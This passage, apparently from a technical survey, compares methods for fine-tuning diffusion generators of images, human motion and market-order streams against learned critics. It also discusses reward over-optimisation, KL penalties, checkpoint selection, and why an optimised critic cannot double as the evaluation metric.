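| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, for several noisy copies | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 1, from a random late step | 0.3427 |

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one matrix of derivatives for every recorded step, so the gradient's length can grow exponentially. If each step stretches it by 10%, 50 steps make it about 117 times as long. Clark and colleagues saw the gradient's length grow sharply with $K$. Limiting the length helped full DRaFT but did not close the gap.

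DRaFT-LV adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it with one denoising step, scores the result, and repeats this with fresh noise. It then adds up the gradients, which averages over small changes in the image, much like the noise-averaging repair. With two extra noised copies of each image, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite effect of chain length. Their HPSv2 score, on a scale about ten times as large, was 2.91 with one recorded step, 3.14 with ten, and 3.30 with a random number up to 50. The two studies differ in base model, prompts and length of training, so comparing them doesn't show how many steps to record. Recording the whole chain every time worked badly in both. When Prabhudesai and colleagues tried it, the generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts.

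Shorter chains only delay such a collapse. In experiments by Clark and colleagues, images tuned on an aesthetic critic improved at first, but the generator ended up making very similar high-scoring pictures. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the critic's units during training did not prevent this. Adding a reward for variety made the images differ more but lowered their aesthetic score. A generator tuned on human-preference critics also drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

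In another experiment, they tuned a generator using the gradient of a standard classifier. For example, they asked for a mouse but rewarded images that the classifier labelled as a cat. The tuned generator gave the animals cat-like textures but left their shapes mostly unchanged.

### Policy gradients

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO, which treats denoising as a series of random choices. Each step computes a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ and adds fresh noise:

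$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Only the finished image $x_0$ gets a score. *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) writes the gradient, for a prompt $c$, as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; C(x_0, c)\right]$$

For normally distributed noise, each logarithm's gradient is $\epsilon/\sigma_t$ multiplied by the derivative of the mean. The update therefore moves the mean towards the noise that preceded a high score, and does not use the critic's gradient. Group-relative successors such as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO generate several images for the same prompt and subtract the group's average score from each image's score, so that only above-average images become more probable.

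Small bumps matter less to these methods because the random noise blurs them. If a generator adds normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a sample $x$, then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] \;=\; \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla C(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

The expression on the left uses only the critic's scores, and the one on the right uses its gradient. Both equal the slope of the noise-averaged score $C_\sigma$ from the previous section, where narrow bumps disappear. Backpropagation is also protected from these bumps if it averages over the same noise. But DRaFT and AlignProp normally use a sampler that adds no noise after the start, which would let a flexible enough generator place its samples on individual peaks.

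#### The price in samples

With equal noise, the two estimates agree on average but vary by different amounts from sample to sample. An example is the earlier bumpy critic, which adds $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to the true quality $x$ of each coordinate. The true slope is 1 in every coordinate. The table gives the standard deviation of each single-sample estimate of this slope when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The score-only version subtracts the average score.

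| Coordinates in the sample | Backpropagation | Scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| 33 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 4,500 | 7.1 | 82 |

The score-only estimate is better with one coordinate, because the critic's gradient varies so much from point to point. When there are many coordinates, they all affect the same score, so changes in the others obscure the effect of any one. A motion in MotionCritic's format has 4,500 coordinates, and at that size the score-only method needs about 135 times as many samples as the gradient method for the same precision. Little of this noise comes from the bumps, since removing them would only reduce it from 82 to 67.

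The comparison changes again if the generator cannot move the coordinates separately, for example if a single parameter shifts all 4,500 by the same amount. The bumps then average out within each sample, and the error from one sample is about 11% of the true gradient with backpropagation and 160% with scores alone. A critic's bumpiness therefore does not by itself rule out using its gradient. One can estimate the gradient of the generator's parameters both ways on several batches and see which estimate varies less for the same computing time.

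#### Over-optimisation without the critic's gradient

DDPO can still exploit a critic. The DDPO paper describes over-optimisation, in which the generator moves too far from the original model to be useful, as a common problem in reinforcement learning and leaves it for future work. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses one form of this problem. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), Kang, Lee and colleagues trained a generator with DDPO on an aesthetic critic. The variety of its images collapsed rapidly, although its aesthetic score never reached that of ReFL or DRaFT.

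Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, argue that policy-gradient training on the last denoising steps worsens over-optimisation, because the image's structure has settled by then and further training mostly overfits fine detail. Their method also skips the early steps, before the image has clear structure, and stops updating once the score levels off. If they are right, DRaFT-1 may worsen over-optimisation too, since it raises the score quickly by training through the last step alone.

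### Two estimates of one target

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that most of these methods approximate the same ideal update. They start from the usual goal of raising the score while paying a penalty $\alpha$ for each unit of KL divergence from the original generator. The best possible generator then produces samples with probability

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x)\,e^{C(x)/\alpha}$$

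Reaching this distribution requires correcting each denoising step by $\nabla V_t(x_t)/\alpha$, where $V_t$ is the value of a partly denoised sample, roughly the expected score of the finished sample. Nobody can compute this value exactly for a large generator, so the methods estimate its gradient.

ReFL and DRaFT use first-order estimates, computed from the critic's gradient. DDPO and its group-relative successors use zeroth-order estimates, computed by multiplying scores by the noise that led to them. First-order estimates vary little, but those based on a one-step guess at the finished image are badly biased early in denoising, when the guess is poor. Zeroth-order estimates based on the finished image's score are unbiased but become very noisy late in denoising.

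In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, Lee and colleagues found that the least biased estimate was not always the most accurate for a given amount of computing. Looking only part of the way ahead sometimes worked better than finishing every sample. Subtracting the average score reduced the error without extra computing.

They then used more samples for the denoising steps that mattered most for each reward. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, one score-only version reached 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute of an earlier method. They took the earlier method's compute from its published results rather than rerunning the method.

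The shared target also limits what a change of method can achieve, because the formula for $p^*$ contains the critic's score, errors included. If the critic scores a bad kind of image very highly, ideal first-order and zeroth-order methods would both make that kind of image more common. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements do not eliminate reward hacking.

### Choosing among finished samples

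Best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the scores, but it has to generate and score $n$ samples for every one it delivers.

A generator can also be trained on its own best samples. Reward-weighted regression uses the ordinary denoising loss but gives high-scoring samples more weight, and a simpler version discards the low-scoring ones. Neither method needs the critic's gradient, but both learn from images the generator has already made, so progress is slow. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on an aesthetic critic for 100 passes and tested on animals that were not in the training prompts. Reward-weighted regression raised the score from 5.64 to 6.04, while DDPO reached 6.82 and AlignProp reached 8.71.

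### Searching the generator's input noise

A generator makes different images from different starting noise, so another option is to keep its weights fixed and search for noise that leads to a high score. Each result is then an image the original generator could have produced, though perhaps only very rarely. ReNO searches by backpropagating the critic's score through the generator to the noise, and it repeats the search for each image.

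Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a small network $f$ to make a useful change to any starting noise $z$ in one go. With $G$ for the fixed generator, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2 - C\big(G(z+f(z))\big)\Big]$$

If $f$ varies slowly with $z$, the first term approximates the KL divergence between the new noise distribution and the old one. Passing two distributions through the same generator cannot increase the divergence between them, so this term also limits how far the distribution of images can move.

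SANA-Sprint, a generator that makes an image in one step, was trained against a combination of four critics. The results were tested on GenEval, which was not used in training.

| Method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged generator | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Generator's weights tuned directly | 0.67 | |
| Noise network | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.79 | 15 |
| ReNO | 0.81 | 30 |

Tuning the generator directly against the same four critics used for the noise network made it worse at following prompts. With four denoising steps, the gap between the two methods was wider, with direct tuning scoring 0.62 and the noise network 0.77. Both methods follow the critics' gradients, so the difference must come from something else. One possible reason is that the noise network leaves the generator's weights fixed. Another is that its training penalises the size of the change, while the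 corresponding KL penalty is too hard to compute when tuning a one-step generator directly.

#### Searching without gradients

*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZeNO, which optimises the generator's input noise using scores alone. Each iteration makes 16 slightly altered copies of the current noise, generates an image from each and scores it. It then moves the noise towards the alterations that scored above average and away from the rest, adds a little fresh noise, and rescales the result to its usual length.

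Kim and colleagues compared this with following the gradient on a two-dimensional problem. The data formed three clusters, each with a different reward, and a simple generator mapped each starting point to a nearby cluster. Because the problem was small, they could calculate how often an ideal search would end in each cluster.

| Search | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | KL divergence from ideal |
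|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 13.9% | 67.3% | 18.8% | |
| ZeNO | 14.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% | 0.0026 |
| Gradient | 41.2% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 0.2481 |

The gradient search ended with a lower average reward than no search at all. Larger steps barely helped, so the problem was the direction of the steps. The gradient only describes how the score changes very close to a point, and following it often led to a nearby cluster with a poor reward. This can happen even when the score surface is perfectly smooth, so it is a separate problem from bumps in the surface. Working in two dimensions also favours a score-only search, because 16 random alterations cover the possible directions well.

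On real images, the case against gradients is weaker. Kim and colleagues optimised PickScore, an image critic, for the one-step generator SDXL-Turbo, starting from an average score of 21.65. ORIGEN, a gradient method, lowered the average to 21.50, but Ψ-Sampler, which also uses gradients, raised it to 23.35, and ZeNO raised it to 23.43. Best-of-$n$ reached 23.08, about 80% of ZeNO's gain, with no search procedure. When the reward came from a detector that checked the position of objects, best-of-$n$ scored 90% and ZeNO 68%. These are all scores that the methods were optimising, so they do not show whether people would like the images better.

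Over its 200 iterations, ZeNO generates and scores 3,200 images for every image it delivers. This can still be worthwhile if no gradient exists. Kim and colleagues designed proteins using a reward that required two other programs to propose a sequence for each structure and fold that sequence back into a structure. ZeNO raised the share of usable designs from 14% to 32% for the larger of two generators.

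### Keeping the gradient but limiting its reach

Kang and colleagues tried to keep the efficiency of gradients while reducing over-optimisation. Their method, SQDF, takes a partly denoised sample $x_t$, denoises it by one more step, and jumps to an estimate of the finished image. A consistency model, a network trained to make that jump accurately from any noise level, supplies the estimate $f(x_{t-1})$. The loss is

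$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\gamma^{\,t-1}\,C\big(f(x_{t-1})\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient passes through only one step of the generator being tuned, which avoids the long chain of derivatives. The factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and reduces the influence of early steps, where the estimate is least reliable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first of 50 steps would count 0.6% as much as the last. The method also stores and reuses earlier samples so that the generator continues to produce rare but good kinds of image.

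In one experiment, each method could query an aesthetic critic only a limited number of times. SQDF and SEIKO, an earlier gradient method, used the scores to train a substitute critic and followed its gradient. These two methods each had two versions, which encouraged exploration differently. PPO used the scores directly. All the methods had a KL penalty. Kang and colleagues then used the ImageReward critic to measure how well the images matched their prompts, and also measured how much the images differed from one another.

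| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SQDF and SEIKO-Bootstrap have almost the same aesthetic score, but their ImageReward scores are very different. Both use the critic's gradient, so how a method uses it can matter a great deal. PPO, which does not use the gradient, scored badly on ImageReward at a much lower aesthetic score, although its three runs varied widely. Avoiding the gradient was therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

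The contribution of each part of SQDF is less certain. Removing the store of earlier samples raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered DreamSim variety from 0.58 to 0.56. Removing the consistency model instead lowered the score to 7.10 and raised variety to 0.62. Score and variety moved in opposite directions in both cases, so the parts may only have changed how far the optimisation went.

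### Which method to use with a bumpy critic

Published speed comparisons give a rough idea of how much slower training is without the critic's gradient. On the same four processors, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised an aesthetic critic's score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. In their comparison, DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4, a result they obtained from DDPO's developers because a bug had affected the published one. These comparisons all used critics with usable gradients, and they measure the time taken to reach a given score rather than a given quality.

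For a small number of requests, best-of-$n$ needs fewer scored images than training the generator. DDPO scored 50,000 images, which would be enough to choose the best of 16 for 3,125 requests or to run ZeNO for about 16 requests. Beyond a few thousand requests, tuning the generator once needs fewer scored images than best-of-16, although the methods do not reach the same score.

There is little evidence on which method over-optimises least at the same critic score. In a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues, people judged AlignProp's images to be of higher quality than DDPO's in 82% of 500 answers and better matched to the prompt in 64%. But AlignProp had raised the HPSv2 score by 0.56 and DDPO by only 0.13, so this mainly shows that AlignProp had optimised the score further. Kang and colleagues compared methods at equal scores, but they used other critics as judges and were testing a method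 of their own. In Gao's language experiments, best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning gave fairly similar true quality at the same critic score. None of these studies used a critic chosen for its bumpy score surface.

| Method | What the critic must get right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp, SQDF) | The slope at the generator's samples | Memory, and a critic with gradients |
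| Policy gradient (DDPO, Flow-GRPO) | Scores averaged over the sampling noise | Perhaps 25 to 200 times the training time |
| Best-of-$n$ | The order of the top samples | $n$ generations for every output |
| Training on the best samples | The order, or the relative scores, of the generator's samples | Slow progress |
| Noise search with gradients (ReNO) | The slope along changes the generator can make | About 20 to 40 seconds per image |
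| Noise search without gradients (ZeNO) | Scores averaged over small changes in the noise | 3,200 generations per output |

If a critic ranks samples well but its gradient still varies too much after averaging over noise, best-of-$n$ suits small jobs, and a policy gradient is better for large ones.

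## Limiting the optimisation and deciding when to stop

Every method of training the generator needs a limit on how far training goes. Some limits only keep the generator close to its starting point, which slows both good and bad changes. Others add information that the training critic lacks, so they are more likely to reduce exploitation rather than just delay it.

### A penalty on distance

The most common limit subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the expected score:

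$$J_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[C(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{original}})$$

For a diffusion generator that adds fresh noise at every step, the penalty is easy to compute. The tuned and original generators add noise of the same size $\sigma_t$ and differ only in the mean $\mu$, so each step contributes

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t) - \mu_{\text{original}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

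If the two means differ by a tenth of $\sigma_t$ at each of 40 steps, the divergences at those steps add up to 0.2. This total is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of finished images. Computing it requires a frozen copy of the original generator and an extra pass through that copy at each step.

The right $\beta$ depends on the critic's scale, because multiplying every score by 10 weakens the penalty as much as dividing $\beta$ by 10. An alternative is to set a budget for the divergence and stop training when the divergence reaches it. Aouad and colleagues propose a law that suggests how to adjust this budget as the number of comparisons grows.

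He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, work out what the penalty does to the critic's errors. Suppose the original generator produces images $a$ and $b$ equally often. After ideal training, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = e^{(C(a)-C(b))/\beta}$$

If images $a$ and $b$ are equally good but the critic overrates $a$ by one point, $a$ becomes 2.7 times as common as $b$ with $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as common with $\beta = 0.2$. A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) reduces the effect of the error but never reverses it.

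The ideal penalised generator also has the smallest KL divergence of any generator with the same average score. The penalty therefore discourages changes that do not raise the score. It does not specifically target exploits, and it leaves in place those that raise the score a lot with little divergence.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tuned two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs that reached comparable rewards showed similar exploitation. The team describes this result without measuring it, so it is weak evidence on its own, though it agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in language models.

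### Penalising only the suspicious samples

He and colleagues argue that the usual penalty wastes effort on samples the critic scores correctly. Their method, GARDO, applies it only to samples that the training critic ranks much higher than other critics do. For each sample in a batch, they compute

$$U(x) = w(C(x)) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w(\hat C_n(x))$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the sample beats and $\hat C_1, \dots, \hat C_K$ are the other critics. They use two, an aesthetic critic and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training critic but only 30% and 40% on the others has $U = 0.60$. Using ranks avoids the problem of critics with different scales and zero points. In their runs, the penalty applied to only about 10% of samples.

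GARDO also replaces the reference generator with the current one whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. To encourage variety, it uses a vision network to turn each image into a list of features, then measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour among the 24 made for the same prompt. If an image scored above the group's average, GARDO multiplies the image's push on the generator by that distance, so near-duplicates get almost none.

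He et al. tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps to pass GenEval's object checks, then scored the images with critics that were not used as the reward.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, scores not divided by their spread | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
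| Penalty on every sample | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The third row shows the effect of removing a step in which group-relative methods divide score differences by the group's standard deviation. If all the images in a group score nearly the same, that division turns trivial differences into large updates. Removing it helped slightly.

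Penalising every sample protected the other scores, but GenEval reached only 0.81. Because that run never reached 0.95, we can't tell from it whether the penalty prevents exploitation or delays it. GARDO reached 0.95, and its HPSv3 score was 2.54 points higher than the unpenalised run's at the same GenEval score.

This does not contradict Liang and colleagues, who were describing an ordinary penalty, which measures only distance. GARDO also uses two extra critics to decide which samples look wrong, and the gain at equal reward probably depends on that information. He and colleagues list these critics, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, as unseen metrics, but the table leaves them out because they helped to steer the training. The remaining columns are still automatic measures, and the variety weighting directly rewards something close to the last one.

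GARDO's moving reference has the same weakness as the KL term in the MotionCritic experiment. It limits how far the generator can move during each stretch of training, but not its total distance from the original generator. Any lasting protection therefore has to come from choosing the right samples to penalise.

GARDO's protection also weakens with longer training, so even its selective penalty needs a stopping rule. In a second task, rendering text legibly, He and colleagues extended a GARDO run from 600 to 1,400 steps. Text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60, both below the original generator's scores.

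### Keeping the original training loss

Another way to hold the generator back is to continue its ordinary training while tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda L_{\text{critic}}$$

MotionCritic combines the critic loss with the original training loss, computed on real motions and their action labels. Near the original parameters, training settles where the gradients of the two losses cancel. In a direction where the critic loss has slope $g$ and the original loss has curvature $h$, the parameters move by about $\lambda g/h$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the critic loss. For the same slope, they move a hundred times as far where the curvature is 1 as where it is 100. The generator therefore changes most in ways that barely affect the original loss.

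This loss guards against lost variety better than a KL penalty does. Suppose the data contains four kinds of throw in equal numbers, and the original generator reproduces them perfectly. Tuning then makes three of them rare:

| Probability of each rare throw | KL penalty, tuned from original | Divergence of the data from the tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| 0.01% | 1.38 | 5.52 |

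As the three throws become rarer, the divergence in the last column, which ordinary training roughly minimises, grows without limit, but the KL penalty here cannot exceed $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

There is little evidence that keeping the original loss works in tuning. In the MotionCritic run, action accuracy fell after step 600 even though the original loss was kept. The team did not run the same tuning without that loss, so its contribution is unknown.

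### Scaling back a finished update

After training, one can keep only part of the change in the weights:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original generator, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned one. If the tuning used LoRA, you can set $\alpha$ by changing only the multiplier on the added weights.

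For small changes, the gain in score is proportional to $\alpha$ and the KL divergence is proportional to $\alpha^2$. Halving the update therefore keeps about half the gain in score with about a quarter of the divergence. In the earlier extrapolation example, where true quality is $x - x^2/2$, a generator that overshoots to $x = 2$ has gained no true quality. Halving its update brings it back to $x = 1$, where true quality peaks.

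Scaling cannot correct an update that points in a bad direction from the start, and large weight changes may not behave so regularly. None of the experiments in this section tried scaling, but it is attractive because one can test ten values of $\alpha$ without further training.

### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards in a weighted sum changes which exploits increase the total. Suppose leaving out the background raises an object-detection reward by 0.05 and lowers a preference score by 0.08. With equal weights of 1, the exploit lowers the total by 0.03. If the preference score's weight is cut to 0.1, the exploit raises the total by 0.042.

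When Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval alone, it drew the requested objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding the preference critic HPS kept the objects and restored richer scenes. They conclude that the second reward delayed and reduced exploitation but did not end it, and they still recommend early stopping.

Their evidence is a set of example images, and they do not say whether the two runs had reached the same GenEval score. They may not have, because training on several rewards slows progress on each. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they trained for 300 iterations on one reward at a time, then on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and the text-matching score CLIP together. GenEval reached 0.976 when trained alone and 0.924 when trained jointly, HPSv2.1 reached 0.364 alone and 0.313 jointly, and CLIP reached 0.303 alone and 0.277 jointly. Some of the milder exploitation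 could therefore reflect less optimisation, which is the objection they raise against the KL penalty.

Equal weights also do not give the scores equal influence. GenEval accounted for 79% of the rise in the joint total because it had far more room to grow than the other two scores. He et al. found that combining scores also slowed learning. Their comparison run gave text accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the two extra critics 0.1 each, and it learned to render text much more slowly than GARDO.

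### One reward and several in human motion

*EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tunes text-driven motion generators on a single reward, the similarity between a motion and its description. It updates the generator after every denoising step and blocks the gradient from flowing back to earlier steps, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Tuning the motion generator MLD took 22.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 37.3 for DRaFT with backpropagation through all 50 steps.

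The follow-up, MotionRFT, adds the preference, authenticity and real-motion rewards described earlier. Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on MLD. R-Precision is how often an evaluation network ranks a motion's own description first among several.

| Measure | Real motion | Original MLD | One reward (EasyTune) | Several rewards (MotionRFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.194 | 0.137 |
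| R-Precision | 0.511 | 0.504 | 0.568 | 0.577 |
| Foot floating | 0.0781 | 0.1941 | 0.1685 | 0.1224 |
| Jitter | 0.0219 | 0.0101 | 0.0127 | 0.00853 |
| Amount of movement | 0.0452 | 0.0341 | 0.0317 | 0.0357 |
| Variety for one description | | 2.267 | 1.501 | 1.476 |

With one reward, FID improved, but jitter rose and the motions became less dynamic. With several rewards, every physical measure improved by the team's criteria, which the team takes as evidence against reward hacking.

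The jitter figures do not support that reading well. Real motion has a jitter of 0.0219, higher than any generator's, so the single-reward model moved towards real motion on this measure and the multi-reward model moved away from it. Foot floating and the amount of movement are better evidence, since MotionRFT came closest to real motion on both. Variety fell by about a third under either method. Both tuned generators also match their text descriptions better than real motion matches its own, which may mean they have learned to produce features that text-matching networks score highly.

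The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra rewards either, because MotionRFT also changed the training schedule. If the rewards did help, it was most likely because of the reward for resembling the corresponding real motion. That reward far outweighs the preference and authenticity rewards, and it works somewhat like continuing to train on the original data.

Gains on other metrics don't show that people prefer the motions. The team also ran a human test, in which five people rated each motion for 100 descriptions and favoured EasyTune over the original MLD on every criterion. The test did not include MotionRFT, so it is still unknown whether people prefer motions from a model trained with several rewards to those from a model trained with one.

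Papers disagree about which denoising steps to optimise. MotionRFT spends the last 60% of training on the final 10 of 50 steps. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, object to late steps in image generation for the same reason given in *Do Less, Achieve More*, and apply the preference reward only in the middle steps. Both teams report gains, but on different kinds of data, and neither tested the other's schedule.

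### What to watch during training

The training critic's score cannot reveal its own errors, so a run needs several other curves beside it.

| Curve | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training critic | Average and highest scores on fixed prompts | A few samples supply most of the rise |
| Validation critic | A different critic on the same samples | It levels off or falls while the training critic rises |
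| Diversity | Average feature distance between samples for one prompt | A steady fall |
| Task accuracy | A detector or classifier for what the prompt requested | Any fall larger than the measurement noise |
| Distance moved | KL divergence from the original generator, not from a recent copy | It keeps growing while the validation score does not |

Diversity has to be read alongside the other curves, because samples that ignore the prompt can also differ from one another. This may have happened late in the MotionCritic run.

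Someone should also look at the samples, using the same prompts and starting noise at every checkpoint so that changes are easy to see. Liang and colleagues found that preference critics moved their generators towards recurring styles, colours and layouts, while rule-based rewards led to missing backgrounds and repeated structures. He and colleagues saw noisy images with blurred backgrounds and ripples around edges. In motion, the signs to check for are the wrong action, the same gesture for different requests, floating or sliding feet, and a body that barely moves. The most informative samples are those on which the training critic and another critic disagree most, and GARDO's formula for $U$ can identify them.

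### A run that improved and then got worse

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) followed the whole course of such a run in simulated stock trading. The researchers started with a network that generates the stream of orders and cancellations for Google's shares. They trained a critic to tell real streams from generated ones and tuned the generator to raise the critic's score for its output. The critic kept learning throughout, as in a GAN, and the generator's objective included a KL penalty.

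They measured realism separately with WS-21, the average distance between real and generated data over 21 market statistics, such as trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. Lower is better. In a pilot, they trained three copies of the model with different random seeds for 50 steps. All three improved until about steps 15 to 20, when their WS-21 was 16% to 22% below the starting model's. All three then got worse, and by step 50 two were back near their starting level and the third was 25.4% above it.

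The KL penalty did not prevent this, and monitoring some obvious metrics would not have revealed it. In ten later runs of 30 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model grew steadily. The original training loss on real data had risen by only 0.10% by step 20 and then stayed level, so adding that loss to the objective would have done little to prevent the problem.

The critic's ability to tell generated streams from real ones was more informative. The probability that it scored a real stream above a generated one fell from 62% to about 51% around steps 20 to 25, then rose to 64% as realism declined. But this signal is available only if the critic keeps training rather than being frozen.

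Bismuth and colleagues used the pilot to plan the ten main runs. In each run, they saved a checkpoint every two steps, scored each checkpoint with WS-21 on 2,048 stretches of data from the training period, and kept the best. The best checkpoint came between steps 10 and 20 in every run. On 4,096 stretches from later months, the chosen generators had an average error 17.6% lower than the starting model's.

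They also checked whether choosing the best of several candidates could produce such a gain by luck, by applying the same selection to random weight changes equal in size to the trained ones. The selected models were 5.3% worse than the starting model, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to whether it helps.

The error in the gap between buying and selling prices grew by 34%, but the average hid this. That gap depends on all the orders waiting in the market, but the critic's input contained only the stream of messages. Plotting the separate parts of a validation score as well as its average can reveal such failures.

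### A stopping rule

No study here establishes a universal stopping point, but the following procedure combines what worked:

1. Before training, set a ceiling for the KL divergence and floors for task accuracy and diversity.
2. Run a pilot well past the expected peak to find out roughly where quality turns.
3. In the main run, save checkpoints often enough that several fall before the turn, and score them all on the same prompts with a validation critic.
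4. Stop when a checkpoint breaks one of the limits, or when the validation score has not improved by more than its standard error for three checkpoints in a row.
5. Discard any checkpoint that broke a limit, and have people compare the best two or three of the rest with the original generator.

The choice of three checkpoints in step 4 is a judgement, meant to keep one noisy measurement from ending the run. An accuracy floor of 97% would have stopped the MotionCritic run at step 700 and left step 600 as the latest acceptable checkpoint.

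Picking the best checkpoint makes its score look better than it is. If 15 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of one point, the highest will be about 1.7 points too high on average. In the market pilot, the average improvement shrank from 19.4% on the data used for selection to 17.5% on new data.

New data removes that kind of luck, but not the validation critic's consistent errors. If the critic overrates samples with a certain flaw, selection will favour checkpoints that produce the flaw, and the critic will overrate their new samples too. Bismuth and colleagues used WS-21 both to choose checkpoints and to report the main result, so part of the gain could be specific to that measure. They also compared generated streams with the true continuations message by message, which they had not done during selection, and found that errors built up 26% less over 500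 messages. Using a critic to choose the stopping point shapes the result even if no gradient passes through that critic, so the final evaluation needs a different one.

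## Keeping the evaluation separate from the training loss

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, the MotionCritic paper, sets the rule that a critic can be used as a metric or as a training loss, "but not for both simultaneously". The rule should cover every way a critic can shape a generator's output, including filtering its training data, choosing a checkpoint and picking the best of several samples.

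### Why an optimised score stops being evidence

A result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Training against a critic usually raises the critic's score whether or not quality improves. Suppose the score rises in 99% of the runs that improve quality and in 95% of those that don't. If the probability of improvement was 50% beforehand, a higher score raises it to only 51%. If a blind human test favours the tuned generator in 80% of the runs that improve quality and in 2.5% of those that don't, a favourable result raises the probability from 50% to 97%.

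The optimised score is weak evidence that quality improved, even when it did. In the MotionCritic run, the average score could have risen just as much if tuning had only exploited the critic's errors. We know the motions improved because people compared them.

A score that fails to rise is more informative, because it shows that the optimisation did not work.

A critic also can't be used to compare a system trained against it with one that wasn't, because the first system's score is too high by an unknown amount.

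### Speech models trained on PESQ

PESQ is a hand-designed formula, not a learned critic, but training can exploit it in the same way. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a speech-enhancement network only on a differentiable version of PESQ. Its PESQ score on a standard test set was 3.82, high enough to look like the state of the art. The same network trained on squared error scored 2.78. Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had processed them. They rated the PESQ-trained network's speech worst, below even the unprocessed noisy recordings, probably because of its high-pitched artifacts.

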